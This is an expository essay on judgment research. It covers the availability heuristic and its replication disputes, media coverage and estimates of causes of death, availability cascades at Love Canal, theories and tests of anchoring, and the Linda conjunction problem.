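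According to Tversky and Kahneman, people judge how often two things have occurred together partly by how strongly one brings the other to mind. Suspiciousness makes people think of eyes, so the pair seems frequent. They tested this with a recording in which 16 pairs of personality traits each appeared between one and four times. Half the pairs were related, such as "selfish" and "greedy", and half were not, such as "lucky" and "discreet". Listeners who heard the first trait of a pair recalled the second 41% of the time for related pairs and 19% for unrelated pairs. Other listeners estimated how often each pair had appeared. Their estimates were generally accurate, with what Tversky and Kahneman called a slight but highly systematic bias toward the related pairs. Association clearly affects these judgments, but this bias is much weaker than the stubborn false beliefs that the Chapmans found.

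A clinician could make a similar mistake with patients. Suicidal patients are memorable, and nearly all those a clinician remembers may have been severely depressed. The clinician may conclude that a severely depressed patient is likely to attempt suicide, although most depressed patients never do. To judge the risk, the clinician needs to know what share of similar patients attempted suicide, which requires remembering the less dramatic cases too. Tversky and Kahneman invented this example and had no data on clinicians' judgments of suicide.

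### How much people recall and how easy it feels

Tversky and Kahneman wrote that people judge by the ease of recall, but their experiments cannot distinguish this from the simpler process of counting what they recall. People who heard the list of names remembered about 50% more famous names than obscure ones. They may have judged by that count, without noticing how easily each name came to mind. The psychologist Shelley Taylor pointed out in 1982 that counting would make the shortcut rather trivial, since people always judge by what comes to mind.

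Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1990), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, separated the effect of how many examples people recall from the effect of how easily they recall them. They asked 40 female students in Germany to describe either six or twelve occasions on which they had behaved assertively, or six or twelve on which they had behaved unassertively. Most people could easily find eight or nine examples but struggled to find more than ten. People who judge by the number of examples should therefore feel more assertive after listing twelve assertive acts than after listing six, while people who judge by ease should feel less assertive, because the struggle suggests that such acts are rare.

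The students' ratings followed how easily they could recall examples. On a ten-point scale, they rated their assertiveness at 6.3 after listing six assertive examples and 5.2 after listing twelve. With unassertive examples, they rated it at 5.2 after six and 6.2 after twelve. The pattern fell just short of statistical significance, but was significant in a second experiment with 158 students. In that experiment, Schwarz and colleagues also checked whether people asked for twelve examples had run out of good ones. Independent judges rated the last two examples on a sample of the students' lists, and found those on the longer lists at least as extreme as those on the shorter ones.

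In the third experiment, 78 women listened to meditation music while they wrote their examples. Schwarz and colleagues told some of them that the music helped people remember assertive behaviour, and told others that it helped with unassertive behaviour. A woman who easily remembered six assertive acts could attribute the ease to the music if she had heard that it helped with such memories. Otherwise, the ease seemed to come from her own character. A woman who struggled to find twelve could blame the music if she had heard that it helped with unassertive memories, but otherwise the difficulty seemed to come from her own character. The table gives the women's average self-ratings on a nine-point scale, where higher means more assertive.

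| Behaviour recalled | Examples | Music could not explain the ease or difficulty | Music could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 6 | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| Assertive | 12 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Unassertive | 6 | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| Unassertive | 12 | 4.4 | 4.0 |

The earlier pattern returned when the women could not attribute the ease or difficulty of recall to the music, but it reversed when they could, so that twelve examples had more effect than six. This supports the claim that people treat the feeling of ease as information and ignore it when they think it has an irrelevant cause. However, each average came from only nine or ten women, and in this experiment they did not find twelve examples significantly harder to recall than six. *The availability heuristic revisited* (Wänke, Schwarz and Bless, 1995) used the same method to study judgments of frequency in 28 undergraduates. The students gave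 the lowest estimates when they believed that something irrelevant had helped them remember and the highest when they believed it had hindered them.

Hundreds of experiments have repeated the comparison between few and many examples. *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* (Weingarten and Hutchinson, 2017) collected 582 results from 142 published and unpublished papers. In the experiments that aimed to reproduce the standard effect on a directly related judgment, the average correlation between the number of examples requested and the judgment was 0.25, which corresponds to a difference of about half a standard deviation between the two groups (d of about 0.5). In the experiments that also asked participants how easy the task felt, the feeling of ease accounted for about half of the effect (0.114 of the correlation, with 0.105 left over). The rest must have other causes. For example,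 people who search for many examples may also think of more counterexamples.

Weingarten and Hutchinson found signs that researchers had left some unsuccessful experiments unpublished. Small studies need large effects to reach statistical significance, so when unsuccessful ones go unpublished, the small studies that remain show larger effects than the big ones. One correction fits a line through the results and extends it to an imaginary study with no sampling error. It gave a correlation of 0.10, and a variant that fits a curve gave 0.19. Following a standard rule, they preferred 0.19 because the straight line tends to understate a real effect.

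The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack disputed this result in *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a post on the blog Replication Index. He noted that the correction had given every result the same weight. Seven results with fewer than ten participants each had pulled the line upward. When Schimmack weighted the results by sample size, the straight-line estimate fell to 0.006, though a few very large samples then strongly influenced it. He also collected 128 published tests, of which 83% were statistically significant, and estimated from the distribution of their results that only 8% would have been significant if researchers had published every test. Five of the studies with strong evidence came from Lawrence Sanna, a psychologist who later retracted eight articles.

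The large experiments agree better with Schimmack. Replication Index describes a project that repeated 12 experiments on a nationally representative sample and replicated all of them except the assertiveness experiment, which it ran with 1,323 participants. In 2021, Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer repeated that experiment with 661 people and found no effect on ratings of assertiveness. They also ran three experiments, with 312 to 350 people each, on how confident eyewitnesses are when they identify someone. In three of the four studies, people found it harder to list more items, as intended, but their judgments did not change in any of the four.

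The assertiveness effect is therefore probably absent or too small to matter. Schimmack suggests that people have settled views of their own character, which a few minutes of recall would hardly change. He thinks ease might still affect judgments on topics where people have no firm opinion, such as how cheap a shop is, because a few studies on such topics have strong results. The dispute does not undermine the 1973 findings, because Tversky and Kahneman's participants did misjudge the lists and patterns, whatever the reason. It does weaken the explanation that they relied on a feeling of ease, and makes it more likely that they relied on what they could remember or construct.

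### Causes of death and the news

In the last part of the 1973 paper, Tversky and Kahneman discussed events that nobody can count in advance, such as a war or a flood. They suggested that people judge how likely these are by recalling similar events or by imagining how they might come about. A driver who passes an overturned car will for a while think accidents more likely, and a film about an accidental nuclear war may have a similar effect. They had no experiments on this, but they cited a 1962 study by the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people living on flood plains were "very much prisoners of their experience" and had trouble imagining floods worse than those they had seen.

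In 1978 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues published what became the standard example of availability outside the laboratory. They asked people how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. People tend to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones, so the researchers fitted a curve to this tendency and looked for causes whose estimates lay far above or below it. The most overestimated included botulism, tornadoes, floods, homicide, car accidents and cancer, which they described as sensational. Most of the underestimated causes, such as diabetes, stroke, asthma and heart disease, were "undramatic, quiet killers".

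They suspected that news coverage distorted people's estimates. The newspaper coverage they analysed never mentioned 19 of the 41 causes of death, including diabetes and breast cancer. Tornadoes, which kill few people, were the eighth most reported cause. Homicide was 23% less frequent than suicide but was reported 9.6 times as often and took up 15 times as much space. If people judge frequency by the instances they remember, and most of these come from the news, they should overestimate the frequency of causes that the news overreports. Kahneman still drew this conclusion in 2011, writing that "estimates of causes of death are warped by media coverage".

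Lichtenstein and colleagues had not tested statistically whether dramatic and undramatic causes differed in newspaper coverage or in people's judgments. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, did so for their data and for two later datasets that covered both news and judgments. Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser collected one in Germany in 2005, and Pachur and two colleagues collected the other in Switzerland in 2012. Pachur classed 22 causes as dramatic and 17 as undramatic, following the descriptions by Lichtenstein's group. As a check, he asked 250 Americans to rate how dramatic each cause was, and their ratings mostly agreed with his classification.

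He then ranked the causes by actual deaths, by media coverage and by people's estimates. A cause counted as overreported if it ranked higher in coverage than in actual deaths, and as overestimated if it ranked higher in people's estimates than in actual deaths. To test whether dramatic causes were overreported or overestimated more often, he calculated Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are if dramatic and undramatic causes differ with how likely they are if the causes don't differ. A factor below 1 favours no difference.

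| Data | People | Bayes factor for a difference in coverage | Bayes factor for a difference in judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1978 | 74 | 747 | 8.2 |
| Germany, 2005 | 45 | 1.9 | 0.22 |
| Switzerland, 2012 | 85 | 15,941 | 0.22 |
| All three together | 204 | 2,430 | 0.14 |

The news overreported dramatic causes in all three countries. The German evidence was strong (a factor of 62) when Pachur used the ratings of drama instead of the two categories, although it looks weak in the table. People's judgments were distorted in the same way only in the 1978 data. In the combined data, the gap between dramatic and undramatic causes was eight times as large in coverage as in judgments, and the evidence favoured no difference in judgments by about seven to one.

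Pachur also found eight datasets in which researchers had collected judgments but had not measured coverage. When he added these, the Bayes factors for all eleven were 0.40 with the two categories and 0.67 with the ratings, both too close to 1 to settle the matter. People did tend to overestimate a cause slightly more if it was more dramatic. The full evidence therefore rules out the large distortion described in popular accounts, but not a small one.

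Pachur thinks that people draw on deaths among their family, friends and acquaintances. In all three studies with data on news coverage, participants also reported how many deaths from each cause they knew of in their own social circle. These reports predicted their estimates even after he controlled for the true death rates and coverage, with a Bayes factor of about 120. Coverage did not predict the estimates in the three datasets combined, with a Bayes factor of 0.17. The number of deaths in people's circles was also a somewhat better guide to the true rates than news coverage was. On this account, people still judge by the instances they remember, but they discount those they know only from the news.

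This evidence is correlational, and people can learn only so much from deaths in their own circle. Someone who knows nobody killed by botulism or a tornado cannot tell from that circle which kills more people. Pachur's measure also detects only changes in the order of the causes, so it would miss an exaggeration that left the order unchanged. He does not deny that the news can affect how much people worry about a danger, and their worry may depend on different things than their estimates of its death toll.

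### Availability cascades

Fear of a danger can also spread through a community in ways that individual memory does not explain. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that this can happen through an availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible the more people express it, and so more people express it.

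An availability cascade begins when someone, perhaps an activist or a reporter, raises an alarm. Most people know little about the danger and reasonably take other people's concern as evidence that it is real. When they repeat the concern, they add to the apparent evidence for everyone else. Some people who have doubts keep quiet, or even join in, because they do not want to seem callous or ignorant, so public discussion becomes more one-sided than private opinion. The constant talk makes examples of the danger easy to recall, so by Tversky and Kahneman's argument the danger seems more probable. Repetition may also affect belief more directly, since people tend to find a claim truer if they have heard it before. Politicians respond to the demand for action, and their response makes more news. Kuran and Sunstein call activists who set out to start a cascade "availability entrepreneurs", and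 accept that such campaigns sometimes do good by drawing attention to a real danger.

One of their cases is Love Canal, a neighbourhood of Niagara Falls, New York. A chemical company had buried about 20,000 tons of waste there by 1953, and a school and houses were later built around the site. In the late 1970s, after local newspapers reported that chemicals were seeping into basements, residents led by Lois Gibbs campaigned for the government to move them. In August 1978 the state's health commissioner advised pregnant women and children under two to leave the nearest homes. In May 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency announced that a study had found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. The study had no proper comparison group. Within days, President Carter declared an emergency that allowed hundreds more families to move, and by the end of the year Congress had created the Superfund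 programme to clean up toxic waste sites.

Later research gives some support to the view that fear went beyond the evidence. In 1981 state researchers reported that cancer rates at Love Canal were no higher than elsewhere in the state, and a federal study found no more chromosome damage in residents than in people from other parts of the city. In 1987 the Environmental Protection Agency compared its experts' rankings of environmental problems with public opinion. Toxic waste sites were among the public's greatest worries, but the experts ranked them much lower. However, a 1984 study found an excess of underweight babies in one part of the neighbourhood during the years of dumping, which partly supports the residents' suspicion of harm.

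The history of Love Canal cannot show that a cascade caused the fear. Fear also spreads quickly when people respond sensibly to new information, and residents had learned that there were chemicals in their basements and that officials had warned pregnant women. To identify a cascade, a researcher would need to show that the fear kept growing after the evidence had stopped getting worse, or that many people privately doubted what they said in public. Kuran and Sunstein relied on case histories, which rarely contain such evidence. Pachur's results also cast doubt on the step in the cascade account in which heavy coverage makes people overestimate a danger. But the campaign at Love Canal did not depend on anyone's estimate of annual deaths, and his data leave open whether coverage increases the kind of worry that drove it.

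## Anchoring and the 1974 article

Anchoring is the pull of a numerical estimate toward a number considered beforehand. Tversky and Kahneman made it the third heuristic in their 1974 article in *Science*. They proposed that people often estimate an unknown quantity by adjusting some starting number, and that they usually adjust too little. For this last point they cited a 1971 paper by Slovic and Lichtenstein.

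### The wheel and the product

In the best-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100 in front of participants. People first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. Kahneman wrote in 2011 that the wheel was rigged to stop only at 10 or 65. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. This 20-point difference was more than a third of the 55-point gap between the two numbers on the wheel. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

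Numbers in everyday life usually carry some information. A house's asking price, for example, is some evidence of what the house is worth, so a buyer has good reason to be influenced by it. Participants in the wheel experiment had no such reason, because they believed that chance had picked the number.

The other experiment came from the 1973 paper on availability. Tversky and Kahneman gave Israeli high-school students five seconds to estimate a product written on the blackboard. One group of 87 students saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and another group of 114 saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending. The correct answer is 40,320.

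In five seconds, people can do only a few steps of the multiplication. Someone who starts from 8 soon passes 300 (8 × 7 × 6 = 336), while someone who starts from 1 reaches only 24 after four numbers. Both then have to estimate the full product from their partial result. They guess too low because the product grows faster and faster, and the one who started from 1 guesses lower because their partial result is smaller.

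In 1973 Tversky and Kahneman described this as extrapolation from a partial computation, and in 1974 they called it anchoring. The two descriptions are compatible, but the fact that they switched so easily shows how loosely they had defined the heuristics. In a short retrospective in *This Week's Citation Classic*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) acknowledged that some critics found "the theory too vague and the phenomena too elusive".

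### Compound bets and narrow ranges

Tversky and Kahneman also used anchoring to explain errors in judging events made up of several parts. Their main example was an experiment by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel, in which people chose between bets on drawing marbles from a bag. Each marble went back into the bag after it was drawn.

| Bet | How to win | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Draw red once from a bag that is 50% red | 0.50 |
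| Conjunctive (everything must happen) | Draw red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red | 0.48 |
| Disjunctive (one thing must happen) | Draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red | 0.52 |

The chance of drawing seven reds in a row is 0.9 to the seventh power. The chance of two reds is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the chance of four is 0.81 × 0.81, or about 0.656. The chance of six is then 0.656 × 0.81, or about 0.531, and the chance of seven is 0.531 × 0.9, or about 0.478. The disjunctive bet loses only if all seven draws miss, which also has a probability of 0.9 to the seventh power, so it wins with a probability of about 1 − 0.478 = 0.522.

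Most people preferred the conjunctive bet to the simple one, and the simple bet to the disjunctive one, so both times they chose the bet that was less likely to win. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the chance of a single draw and adjust too little, downward from 90% for the conjunctive bet and upward from 10% for the disjunctive bet. The chances of winning in each pair differ by only about two percentage points, so the choices show the direction of the error but not its size. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that other studies of gambles and probability judgments had found the same tendencies.

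Tversky and Kahneman thought that anchoring could explain some false beliefs about plans and risks. A plan usually succeeds only if every step does. If ten independent steps each have a 95% chance of success, the plan has about a 60% chance, so a planner who starts from 95% and adjusts too little will be too optimistic. A complex system such as a nuclear reactor can fail if any essential part fails. If it has a thousand independent parts that each have a one in a thousand chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%, though each part looks very safe. Tversky and Kahneman had no data on real planners or engineers, and planners may be too optimistic for other reasons, such as wanting the project approved.

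In their last example, an analyst asks an expert for a low and a high value of, say, a stock index, such that the expert is 98% sure the true value lies between them. If the expert's confidence is justified, the true value will fall outside such ranges on 2% of questions. In most of the studies Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, it fell outside on about 30%. They suggested that people start from their best estimate and move too little in each direction, which makes the range too narrow.

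To test this, they used 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. For each one, some participants chose a low or high value that they thought the truth had only a 10% chance of lying beyond. Other participants saw the median of these values and gave the odds that the truth did not lie beyond it. Without bias, their median answer should have been 9 to 1, but it was 3 to 1. The first group was overconfident, because the truth lay beyond the values 24% of the time. The second group was too cautious, because they gave an average probability of 34% to outcomes that happened 26% of the time.

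So how people are asked changes how confident they appear to be, as the anchoring account implies. But the result does not show which anchor they used. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that the people who gave odds may have started from either the value in the question or a 50–50 chance.

### The argument of the 1974 article

Tversky and Kahneman argue for each of the three heuristics by pointing to the errors it should produce. They list thirteen kinds of error in all.

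| Heuristic | When people use it | Errors listed |
|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | Judging whether something belongs to a class or comes from a process | Ignoring base rates; ignoring sample size; misconceptions of chance; predictions as extreme as the evidence; the illusion of validity; misconceptions of regression |
| Availability | Judging how frequent a class is or how plausible a development is | Errors from how easily instances come to mind; from how easily people can search for them; from how easily they can imagine them; illusory correlation |
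| Anchoring | Estimating a number when a relevant value is at hand | Insufficient adjustment; misjudging compound events; ranges that are too narrow |

The main weakness of this argument is that a different mental process could produce the same errors. Finding the predicted errors therefore supports the claim that people used a heuristic but does not prove it.

Tversky and Kahneman deny that wishful thinking or rewards and penalties distorted the answers. Several of the errors persisted when experimenters encouraged accuracy and paid for correct answers. This is convincing for their own problems, since people have little reason to care whether K is more common as the first or third letter of a word. But it is weak evidence about political beliefs, where people may badly want one answer to be true.

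They also claim that experts err when thinking intuitively. People with training in statistics avoid elementary mistakes such as the gambler's fallacy, but they make similar ones in "more intricate and less transparent problems". The evidence came from the psychologists who overrated small samples in 1971 and the graduate students who judged Tom W. by his resemblance to a stereotype.

Tversky and Kahneman argue that experience does not correct such errors. Everyone sees many examples of chance variation, but people do not sort their experience in a way that would reveal the rule. For example, average word length varies more from line to line than from page to page because a line is a smaller sample, but readers do not keep track of word length. Likewise, few people keep a tally of everything they called 90% certain, so they would not find out if only half of it came true.

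Tversky and Kahneman also argue in the article that a person's probabilities are acceptable only if they fit everything else the person believes. Some theorists of probability held that it was enough for the probabilities to be consistent with one another. Tversky and Kahneman object that a believer in the gambler's fallacy could pass this test by consistently raising the probability of tails after each head, even though that person probably also believes that a coin has no memory, which conflicts with the fallacy. They concede that there is no simple procedure for checking this fit.

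Tversky and Kahneman say that the heuristics are "highly economical and usually effective". But the article lists only failures, so a reader could easily conclude that people reason badly in general, which is a stronger claim than theirs. In their 1983 retrospective, they recalled spending most of 1973 writing and revising the article. By 1983, more than 420 publications had cited it, and several collections in economics, public policy, statistics and cognitive science had reprinted it.

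### Three explanations of anchoring

Anchoring is easy to produce, but psychologists still disagree about its cause. The oldest explanation is insufficient adjustment, which Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) illustrate with the length of the Mississippi in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*. Someone asked whether the river is longer or shorter than 1,200 miles decides that it is longer, then adjusts upward until they reach a value that seems reasonable. If they would accept anything between 1,800 and 3,000 miles, they will stop near 1,800, whereas they would stop near 3,000 if they had started from 3,500.

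In *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997), Strack and Mussweiler objected that adjustment can explain anchoring only when the anchor lies outside the range a person would accept. In a 1987 study of house valuations, anchors from $65,900 to $83,900 all influenced people's estimates for a house listed at $74,900. All of these anchors were plausible, so people would have had no reason to adjust away from them.

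Strack and Mussweiler's alternative, the selective accessibility model, explains anchoring through memory. To decide whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles, people consider the possibility that it is about that long and look for facts that fit, such as the distance from the north of the United States to the south. With an anchor of 200 miles, they may think only of the length of Louisiana. When they then estimate the river's length, those facts come to mind easily, so the estimate is close to the anchor. People who already know the length don't need to search and should not be affected.

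They tested this against a simpler possibility, that the number merely comes back to mind when people make their estimate. They asked 32 students at the University of Würzburg about the Brandenburg Gate or Cologne Cathedral, for example whether the Gate is taller or shorter than 150 metres (25 metres for other students). Half the students then estimated the same dimension and half a different one, such as the Gate's width. The high anchor raised estimates of the same dimension by 1.75 standard deviations compared with the low anchor, but estimates of a different dimension by only 0.24. A number that merely came back to mind should have affected both estimates about equally, whereas facts about height are of little use for judging width. There were only about eight students per condition, so the sizes of these effects are very imprecise.

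The third explanation, by Frederick and Mochon (2012), is that the anchor changes how people use the scale but not their idea of the object. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) illustrates this with the weight of a giraffe. Without an anchor, 1,000 pounds might seem a reasonable answer. After someone has considered a much smaller weight, 1,000 pounds feels heavier, so they choose a lower number to express the same impression of the animal. Frederick and Mochon found that an anchor changed people's answers on the same scale but not their related judgments on similar scales. This would be hard to explain if the anchor had changed what people remembered about the object.

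This explanation does not easily account for the Brandenburg Gate result, because height and width are both measured in metres and a distorted scale should affect both. *Anchoring without scale distortion* (2021) reports a more direct test. Participants answered the question containing the anchor, then several other comparison questions on the same scale, and then gave their estimate. The additional comparisons should have diluted any distortion of the scale, but anchoring still occurred.

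Research has also cast doubt on selective recall. Harris and colleagues reported in 2019 that they could not reproduce one of its key results, and in 2021 Štěpán Bahník concluded that anchors do not bring associated examples to mind. Part of the difficulty is that all three accounts predict that estimates will move toward the anchor. In *The anchor integration model*, Turner and Schley (2016) criticized existing theories for predicting the direction of effects but not their size.

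### Testing the adjustment account

Paying people for accurate estimates offered a way to test whether anchoring comes from insufficient adjustment or selective recall. If people stop adjusting too early because they lack motivation, payment should make them adjust further. If they have recalled a biased set of facts, extra effort may not help. In decades of experiments, payment did little to reduce anchoring, and by the late 1990s many researchers had abandoned the adjustment account.

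Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich revived the adjustment explanation for anchors that people produce themselves and already know are wrong, unlike a number from an experimenter. Asked when George Washington became president, for example, many Americans think of 1776, know that it is too early, and adjust to a later year. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001), Epley and Gilovich reported that people who described their thinking aloud mentioned adjusting only from their own anchors. In 2005, they found that rewards and warnings increased adjustment from these anchors but not from an experimenter's. In *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006), they concluded that adjustments from people's own anchors fall short because people stop once they reach a plausible value.

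Simmons and colleagues thought that the real difference was whether people knew which way to adjust, rather than where the anchor came from. People know which way to adjust from 1776, but they are often unsure which way to adjust from an experimenter's number. A person who has guessed upward and then hears about a prize may worry about having gone too far, and move back. When students estimated the population of Colorado after considering 10 million, only 31% of those who had not learned the right direction thought they had adjusted too little, compared with 48% of those who knew it.

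They then gave 249 students ten questions with anchors and offered some of them a chance to win $100 for the most accurate answers. The prize moved estimates further from the anchors only when students knew whether the true answer was higher or lower. In another experiment, 127 students could revise their answers for a chance at a $50 gift certificate. They moved further from absurd anchors, such as 2005 for the first broadcast of the sitcom *Seinfeld*, but slightly back toward believable ones, such as 1995. These results suggest that people do adjust from numbers supplied by others, sometimes in the wrong direction. The results are also compatible with selective recall, because a person could recall a biased selection of facts and also adjust.

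More recent tests have given the adjustment account less support. Epley and Gilovich's experiment on warnings had 48 participants, and Norris (2019) repeated it with three groups of about 200 people each. Norris found no consistent evidence that a warning made people adjust further from their own anchors. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two attempts to reproduce the 2006 results, one failed and one mixed. In the mixed one, anchoring was robust, but its strength did not change with warnings, distraction or a person's liking for hard thinking.

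If adjustment takes time, people in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) registered their predictions in advance and tested this in four experiments with 898 people. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers, and about half of them had only two minutes for thirty rivers. High anchors raised estimates by 1,629 km compared with low anchors in the hurried group and by 1,507 km in the other, and chance could easily produce the difference between the groups. In another, 368 people answered three standard anchoring questions, some with a limit of about seven seconds each. The anchors had a large effect, but the time limit did not change it.

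The other two experiments are less informative because they did not produce ordinary anchoring. When people marked distances between cities on a line, their answers moved away from the anchor, and when they chose between two possible counts of letters on a screen, the anchor had no detectable effect. The evidence against the adjustment account therefore comes mainly from the rivers and the standard questions. Even in those experiments, people under pressure might have adjusted faster without stopping sooner. Röseler and colleagues concede that their tests would miss an adjustment lasting a tiny fraction of a second, but they think such fast adjustment is unlikely because people can describe their steps when asked.

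They reject the idea that people move steadily away from an anchor and stop too soon, but still think some form of adjustment is the most promising explanation. They suggest that people move back and forth, as Simmons and colleagues had proposed. No single account now explains all the results. Others have proposed further causes, such as a reluctance to give extreme answers, or have argued that anchoring is a sensible use of limited effort.

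### False figures that people have rejected

Researchers have used anchoring to explain many practical decisions. *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* mentions prosecutors' demands, caps on damages and sentencing guidelines as possible anchors in court. A sentence that follows the prosecutor's demand too closely may be unjust, but it is not a false belief, because no sentence is factually correct. Anchoring can explain a false belief only when the question has a factual answer. For example, *The Effect of Depth of Processing and Delay on the Anchoring Effect*, a study in a student journal, found that a number seen beforehand shifted people's judgments of how fast glaciers are melting. A delay before the estimate made no significant difference, but one student experiment is weak evidence that the influence lasts.

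A misleading figure is a more serious problem if it still influences people who know it is wrong. The experiment with the $100 prize comes close to testing this. Simmons and colleagues told all the students that the anchors were uninformative. They also told some students whether the correct answer was above or below their anchor, for example that the Mississippi is longer than 1,200 miles or, for those given the high anchor, shorter than 3,500. They measured anchoring by dividing the gap between the average estimates of the low-anchor and high-anchor groups by the gap between the anchors, so that 0 means no influence and 1 means that estimates moved as far as the anchors did.

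The average was 0.51 for students who did not know the direction and 0.32 for those who did. Ruling out the figure therefore removed a little over a third of its influence. On the question about the Mississippi, which is 2,320 miles long, a score of 0.32 would mean that the two groups' estimates were still about 740 miles apart. The prize reduced the influence further, but only for students who knew the direction.

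The information about direction cannot justify the remaining difference between the groups. Learning that a river is longer than 1,200 miles rules out some low values, so it should raise a sensible person's estimate or leave it unchanged. Learning that it is shorter than 3,500 miles should lower the estimate or leave it unchanged. If there was any difference at all, students who started from the low anchor should therefore have given higher estimates than the other group, but they gave lower ones.

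In an experiment on estimating river lengths, Röseler and colleagues presented every anchor as a hint that the true length was above or below it. Estimates were still 1,567 km higher on average for rivers with high anchors than for rivers with low anchors, although the two sets of rivers had the same average length. This evidence is less clear because the anchors were always about half or twice the true length, so people could reasonably have used them as a rough guide.

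In both experiments, people learned that the figure was wrong as soon as they saw it, and most had probably never thought about the quantity before. The results therefore apply better to people with no settled figure in mind than to people who read a correction after believing a false statistic for years. People with no settled figure seem to be common, even among those who give confident wrong answers in surveys. It is also unclear how much of the shift is a change of belief. If Frederick and Mochon are right about even part of the effect, a person can picture the giraffe correctly and still give the wrong weight.

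## The Linda problem and the dispute over frequencies, 1983–2021

Critics could dispute some of the answers that Tversky and Kahneman treated as correct, as Birnbaum did with the cab problem. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) avoided this difficulty by testing the conjunction rule, which holds whatever probabilities a person gives to the separate claims. They called it a "conjunction fallacy" to judge "A and B" more probable than A alone.

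### Linda the bank teller

Participants read that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, that she studied philosophy, and that as a student she cared about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable. One was that she is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller and an active feminist. The others included that she works in a bookstore and that she sells insurance.

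Tversky and Kahneman had written the description to fit a feminist and not a bank teller. When 88 students ranked the statements by how closely Linda resembles the typical member of each group, 85% put "feminist" above "feminist bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller". This is reasonable, since adding feminism makes the description of a bank teller fit her better. But people who ranked the statements by probability gave almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two average rankings. Among students who had never studied statistics, 89% ranked "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller". So did 85% of doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced courses in probability.

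Counting cases shows why this is an error, as it did with the days of rain and gales. If 50 of the women who fit the description are bank tellers, at most 50 of them can be feminist bank tellers.

Counting can also show why the wrong answer is tempting. Suppose 200 of 1,000 bank tellers are active feminists, and the description fits 8 of them and 2 of the other 800. It then fits 4% of feminist bank tellers but only 1% of all bank tellers, so it is much more typical of feminist bank tellers. But ten bank tellers fit it and only eight of them are feminists, so a woman who fits it is still more likely to be a bank teller than a feminist bank teller.

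### Attempts to remove the error

Tversky and Kahneman had expected people to notice that one statement included the other. When people didn't, the researchers tried a series of what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations".

| Version of the Linda problem | People | Share making the error |
|---|---|---|
| Rank eight statements by probability | 88 | 89% |
| Choose the more probable of the two key statements | 142 | 85% |
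| Rate the probability of each on a nine-point scale | 119 | 82% |
| Rate them when one reads "bank teller whether or not" she is a feminist | 75 | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on, for a possible $10 | 60 | 56% |
| Rate them, after taking several statistics courses | 64 | 36% |

Tversky and Kahneman also showed 58 students an argument for each answer. One was that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and the other was that Linda resembles a feminist more than a bank teller. Sixty-five percent of the students found the argument from resemblance more convincing.

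The error depends on the description of Linda. When participants learned only that she was a 31-year-old woman, almost all ranked "feminist bank teller" below "bank teller". It also seems to be a real error rather than a considered opinion, because most of those who made it did not defend it afterwards. One participant accepted the conjunction rule and added, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

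### Doctors and forecasters

Doctors made the same error about patients. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 specialists in internal medicine five problems, one of which described a woman with a blood clot in the lung. Shortness of breath is typical of this condition, and partial paralysis is very atypical. On average, 91% of the doctors ranked an atypical symptom combined with a typical one as more likely than the atypical symptom alone. Of the 62 doctors asked whether they had taken "partial paralysis" to mean paralysis with no other symptoms, 60 said they had not.

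A plausible cause can make an event seem more probable, just as a close resemblance can. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The geometric means, which limit the influence of a few large answers, were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. An invasion gives a reason for the suspension, which is harder to imagine without one.

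Students made a similar error when they read about a meek businessman, once convicted of smuggling, who was under police investigation. In one group, 23% ranked it as more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. In another group, the statement about the killing added that he did it "to prevent him from talking to the police", and 50% ranked it as more likely than drug addiction. The motive makes a better story, but it cannot make the statement more likely, because it rules out killings for any other reason.

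### Other readings of the question

Participants may have answered a different question from the one Tversky and Kahneman meant to ask. In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996), Gigerenzer points out that the *Oxford English Dictionary* lists "plausible" among the meanings of "probable", and it is plausible that Linda is a feminist bank teller. "And" is also ambiguous, since inviting "friends and colleagues" to a party means inviting everyone who is either. Participants might also take "Linda is a bank teller" to imply that she is not a feminist, since the other statement mentions feminism. Gigerenzer estimates from several studies that 20% to 50% of them read it this way.

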